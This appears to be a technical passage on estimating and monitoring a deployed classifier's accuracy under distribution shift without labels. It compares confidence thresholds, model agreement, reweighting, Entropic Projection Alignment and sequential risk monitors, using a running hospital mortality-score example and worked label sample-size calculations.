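A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its predicted class. If these probabilities are right, the expected error on an input is 1 minus the confidence, and averaging this over new inputs gives an estimate of the error rate without labels.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a confidence threshold to estimate error, rather than the confidence scores themselves. If a network is wrong on 10% of held-out training cases, the threshold is set so that 10% of all the held-out cases fall below it. If that threshold is 0.7, and 18% of deployment inputs have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated error rate in deployment is 18%. This method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on various image and text shifts,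 but Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every type of shift.

The mortality score shows how such an estimate can favour the wrong version of a model. Suppose the score predicts death whenever the risk is above 50%, as it is for every patient with a low reading. It is then wrong for 40% of patients with low readings and 10% of the others, or 16% of all patients at the training hospital. The table compares the error rate implied by average confidence with the true error rate. In the aligned rows, alignment has returned the share of low readings to 20%, and at the hospital with changed monitors it has also restored the true readings.

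| Hospital | Readings | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | As recorded | 25% | 25% |
| Covariate shift | Aligned | 16% | 31% |
| Changed monitors | As recorded | 13% | 18% |
| Changed monitors | Aligned | 16% | 16% |

At both hospitals, the version with the lower estimate is less accurate. Alignment restores the readings to their training distribution, so the estimate returns to 16% whether the monitors were faulty or the patients had changed.

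### Agreement between models

Counting how often two models agree also requires no labels. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, use a pattern that holds for many shifts. When many networks' accuracies after a shift, plotted against their accuracies before it, lie along a straight line, the rates at which pairs of these networks agree lie along nearly the same line. An operator can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on training data.

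The pattern does not hold under some shifts, but test-time adaptation often restores it. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy on ImageNet-C. ETA, like Tent, adapts a network by lowering the entropy of its predictions.

| Adaptation | True error | Gap, average confidence | Gap, confidence threshold | Gap, agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 17.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
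| New statistics | 69.1% | 2.9 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Tent | 56.6% | 12.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| ETA | 56.6% | 34.4 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

ETA made the network more accurate but also overconfident, which doubled the error of the average-confidence estimate. The estimate from the agreement line became more accurate, but it requires several networks and labelled training data.

*AETTA* (2024) estimates accuracy using only one network. It switches off random parts of the network several times, counts how often the prediction changes, and corrects for predictions concentrated in a few classes. An operator can use the estimate to decide when to restore an earlier copy of the network.

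However, models that make the same mistake also agree with each other. In the example where alignment swaps the labels, any two classifiers that fit the aligned training data perfectly would agree on every deployment case and be wrong on all of them.

### Reweighting old errors

An operator can also use importance weighting to estimate a model's error on the new inputs, by averaging its errors on labelled past cases weighted to resemble those inputs. As before, this assumes that P(y|x) has stayed the same.

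Leest and colleagues tested the assumption on a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model flags with the share of flagged users who leave. In one simulation, users really became less active. In another, a failed table join set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. An alternative method, label transfer, uses optimal transport to match each new record to a labelled past record, then gives the new record the same label. This method assumes that only the measurements have changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

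| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Label transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when the change it assumes occurs, but does worse than assuming no change when the other one occurs. Neither method works when both changes occur.

Leest and colleagues avoid this problem by using records from the data pipeline, such as a flag that marks each failed join. They reproduce the known fault in labelled past data, then reweight those data using only features that the fault left alone. They can also run the model with and without the fault to estimate how much a repair would improve performance. In simulations with missing values on the TableShift tasks, the estimated gain in F1 was off by 0.7 points on average, while assuming no gain was off by 2.1 points. This method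 comes closest to answering the operator's question without new labels, but someone has to identify the fault first. In a trial on the streaming data, it also missed a sharp fall in performance in a week when the share of users leaving nearly doubled.

### Entropic Projection Alignment

Estimating a weight for every combination of features is difficult when there are many features. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, match only selected averages. Despite its name, the method (EPA) leaves the features unchanged. It looks for weights on the labelled training cases that are as nearly equal as possible, subject to the weighted averages of chosen quantities φ₁(x), …, φ_k(x) equalling their averages in deployment. "Nearly equal" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. The solution always has the form

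weight of case x ∝ exp(ξ₁φ₁(x) + … + ξ_kφ_k(x))

so the method has to find only the k numbers ξ.

For the mortality score, φ is 1 for a low reading and 0 otherwise. The training hospital has 200 patients with low readings and 800 others, and the covariate-shift hospital has equal numbers of each. The weights must therefore satisfy 200 × exp(ξ) = 800, so each patient with a low reading counts four times as much as each patient without one. The estimated error rate is 25%, which is correct for the covariate-shift hospital.

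In their tests, Amoukou and colleagues divide each feature and the model's prediction into ten bins and match the share of cases in each bin. With 20 features, this means matching 210 shares, whereas a full table of combinations of feature bins would have 10²⁰ cells.

The estimate is valid under a condition close to the Ben-David bound:

|deployment error − reweighted training error| ≤ D + λ

D corresponds to ½ d in that bound, but uses the reweighted training data instead of the original. It is the largest gap between training and deployment in how often two models disagree. D is zero if every pattern of disagreement is a weighted sum of the matched quantities and a constant. Matching only the mean does not guarantee this. For example, if the reweighted training inputs are −1 and 1 and the deployment inputs are −2 and 2, both means are zero, but two classifiers with thresholds at 1.5 and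 2.5 never disagree on the training inputs and disagree on half of the deployment inputs. For decision trees, D is guaranteed to be zero only if the method matches every region that any tree could create, so the bins are an approximation.

λ is again the best joint error, so no choice of weights can guarantee a good estimate if the labelling rules differ. At the hospital with changed monitors, EPA would estimate an error of 13% instead of 18%. In this example it gives the same four estimates as average confidence, so it would also choose the wrong version at both hospitals.

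Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA with XGBoost on income, credit and health data. They created 292 covariate shifts by splitting the data on one feature at a time, then repeated the splits while changing the share of positive labels from 20% in training to 50% in deployment. A third test used census data from different states and years. The model's error is the average distance between its predicted probability and the label, and the table gives the average mistake in estimating that error. A domain classifier derives weights by learning to tell the datasets apart, and SEES-C is an earlier weighting method.

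| Shift | Rise in the model's error | EPA | Domain classifier | SEES-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.11–0.21 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| One feature and the labels | 0.27–0.34 | 0.064 | 0.249 | 0.222 |
| State and year | 0.24–0.34 | 0.055 | 0.167 | 0.186 |

EPA took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 448 for SEES-C. Under the covariate shifts, EPA detected 77% of the harmful cases and raised false alarms in 6% of the benign ones. The other two tests contained no benign shifts, so their false-alarm rates of zero are uninformative.

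The result for changed labels is better than expected from the theory, perhaps because matching the predictions picks up part of the rise in positive cases. None of the tests deliberately introduced a measurement fault, which is when an operator would most want to align features.

Amoukou and colleagues also used the weights when adding trees to the model. In the second row's group of shifts, this improved performance by 6%, compared with 4% when all cases had equal weight and 50% when the added trees learned from deployment labels.

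### Monitoring a model that keeps adapting

If an operator checks a model every week with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Sequential tests avoid this by using bounds that hold at every step simultaneously.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, apply such a test to networks that change as they run. They track the running risk, which is the average expected error over all steps so far, using whichever version of the network was active at each step. The monitor raises an alarm when

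lower bound on the running risk > upper bound on the original risk + tolerance

where the original risk is the unadapted network's error on the training distribution. In most of their tests, the tolerance was 5 percentage points and the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

With labels, this guarantee needs little more than independent data and an error measure with a fixed maximum. Without them, Schirmer and colleagues count uncertain predictions. Suppose 30% of incoming cases have an uncertainty above some threshold, and 8% of labelled training cases were above it although the network got them right. The estimated lower bound on the error rate is 30% − 8% = 22%, before an allowance for sampling error. It is valid if

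uncertain but right in deployment ≤ uncertain but right in training + confident but wrong in deployment

where each term is a share of cases, and the deployment terms are averages over all steps so far. Tent makes a network more confident over time, so the monitor resets the threshold at each step using 1,000 labelled training cases.

On ImageNet-C images with severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for each of the four adaptation methods tested. It raised none on undamaged images or on satellite images where the error grew but stayed within the tolerance. When Schirmer and colleagues made Tent collapse by setting its learning rate too high, the monitor detected the collapse shortly afterwards.

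The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed alarms. If a wrong alignment makes the inputs look like training data, the network's uncertainty stays at its training level and the bound never rises. At the covariate-shift hospital, the aligned score's error would be 31% and no alarm would sound. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition on uncertain cases also requires labels.

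With a few true labels, an operator no longer needs that condition. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the unlabelled inputs, and uses the true labels to correct that model's bias. For example, if the second model's labels imply an error of 12% on the unlabelled cases, but understate the error by 3 percentage points on the labelled ones, the corrected estimate is 15%. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is.

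In one test, images became gradually noisier, and the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and a method using only the labels at about step 800, while the label-free monitor raised none. (The monitored network did not adapt, and Schirmer and colleagues designed their threshold rule for networks that do.)

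### How many labels are enough?

Suppose a model's error rate was 10% in training, and the operator wants to know whether it has risen to 15%. Among n randomly chosen labelled cases, the observed error rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. That is 0.30/√n if p is 10% and 0.357/√n if p is 15%.

The operator needs a cutoff between the two rates. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, it must lie 1.645 standard deviations above 10%. To detect a true rate of 15% four times out of five, it must lie 0.84 standard deviations below 15%. Both conditions hold if

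1.645 × 0.30/√n + 0.84 × 0.357/√n = 0.05

which gives √n = 15.9 and n of about 250. The cutoff is then 13.1%, or 33 errors in 250 cases. With only 100 labelled cases, the operator would miss the rise about half the time. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 12.5%, takes about 950 cases.

The cases must be a random sample, but the first ones to be labeled often aren't. For example, the only recent loans with a known outcome are those that borrowers repaid early or defaulted on quickly.

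### Running both versions side by side

The effect of alignment is the difference in performance between the aligned and unaligned versions on the same data, whereas the calculation shows only whether a model has become worse. If each version handled different patients, telling error rates of 10% and 15% apart would take about 540 labelled cases per version. Running both versions on every case would take far fewer. Users need to see only one version's predictions, while the other runs silently, as the old sepsis model did while its successor was tested.

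With two classes, the aligned and unaligned versions are either both right or both wrong when their predictions agree, so the operator can measure the difference in their error rates by labeling only the cases where they disagree. Suppose only the unaligned version is wrong on 7% of cases, only the aligned version on 2%, and both on 8%. Their error rates are 15% and 10%, and they disagree on 9% of cases. A sample of about 220 cases gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only about 20 of those cases need labels.

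An operator needs more labelled cases when outcomes are noisy. At the hospital with changed monitors, alignment changes the prediction for 10% of patients, and the new prediction is right for 60% of those. To distinguish 60% from an even split, the operator needs outcomes for about 150 patients whose prediction changed. Finding that many would take about 1,500 patients. At the covariate-shift hospital, only 40% of the changed predictions are right, so the same check would show that alignment had made predictions worse.

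Before any labels arrive, an operator can put an upper limit on alignment's effect by measuring how often the model's predictions with and without alignment disagree. If they disagree on 1% of cases, alignment can't have changed the error rate by more than one percentage point.

The unaligned version can also serve as a fallback if the aligned one collapses or performs worse in the comparison. But the unaligned version makes more mistakes at the hospital with changed monitors, so it is not automatically the safer choice. An operator can limit the risk of switching in either direction with a canary release, in which the new version first handles a small share of cases.

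Acting on predictions can distort the comparison. If doctors treat the patients whom the aligned score flags, some of those patients survive because of the warning, and the correct warnings then look like errors in the records. An operator can avoid this by running the aligned and unaligned versions for a trial period without showing doctors the scores.
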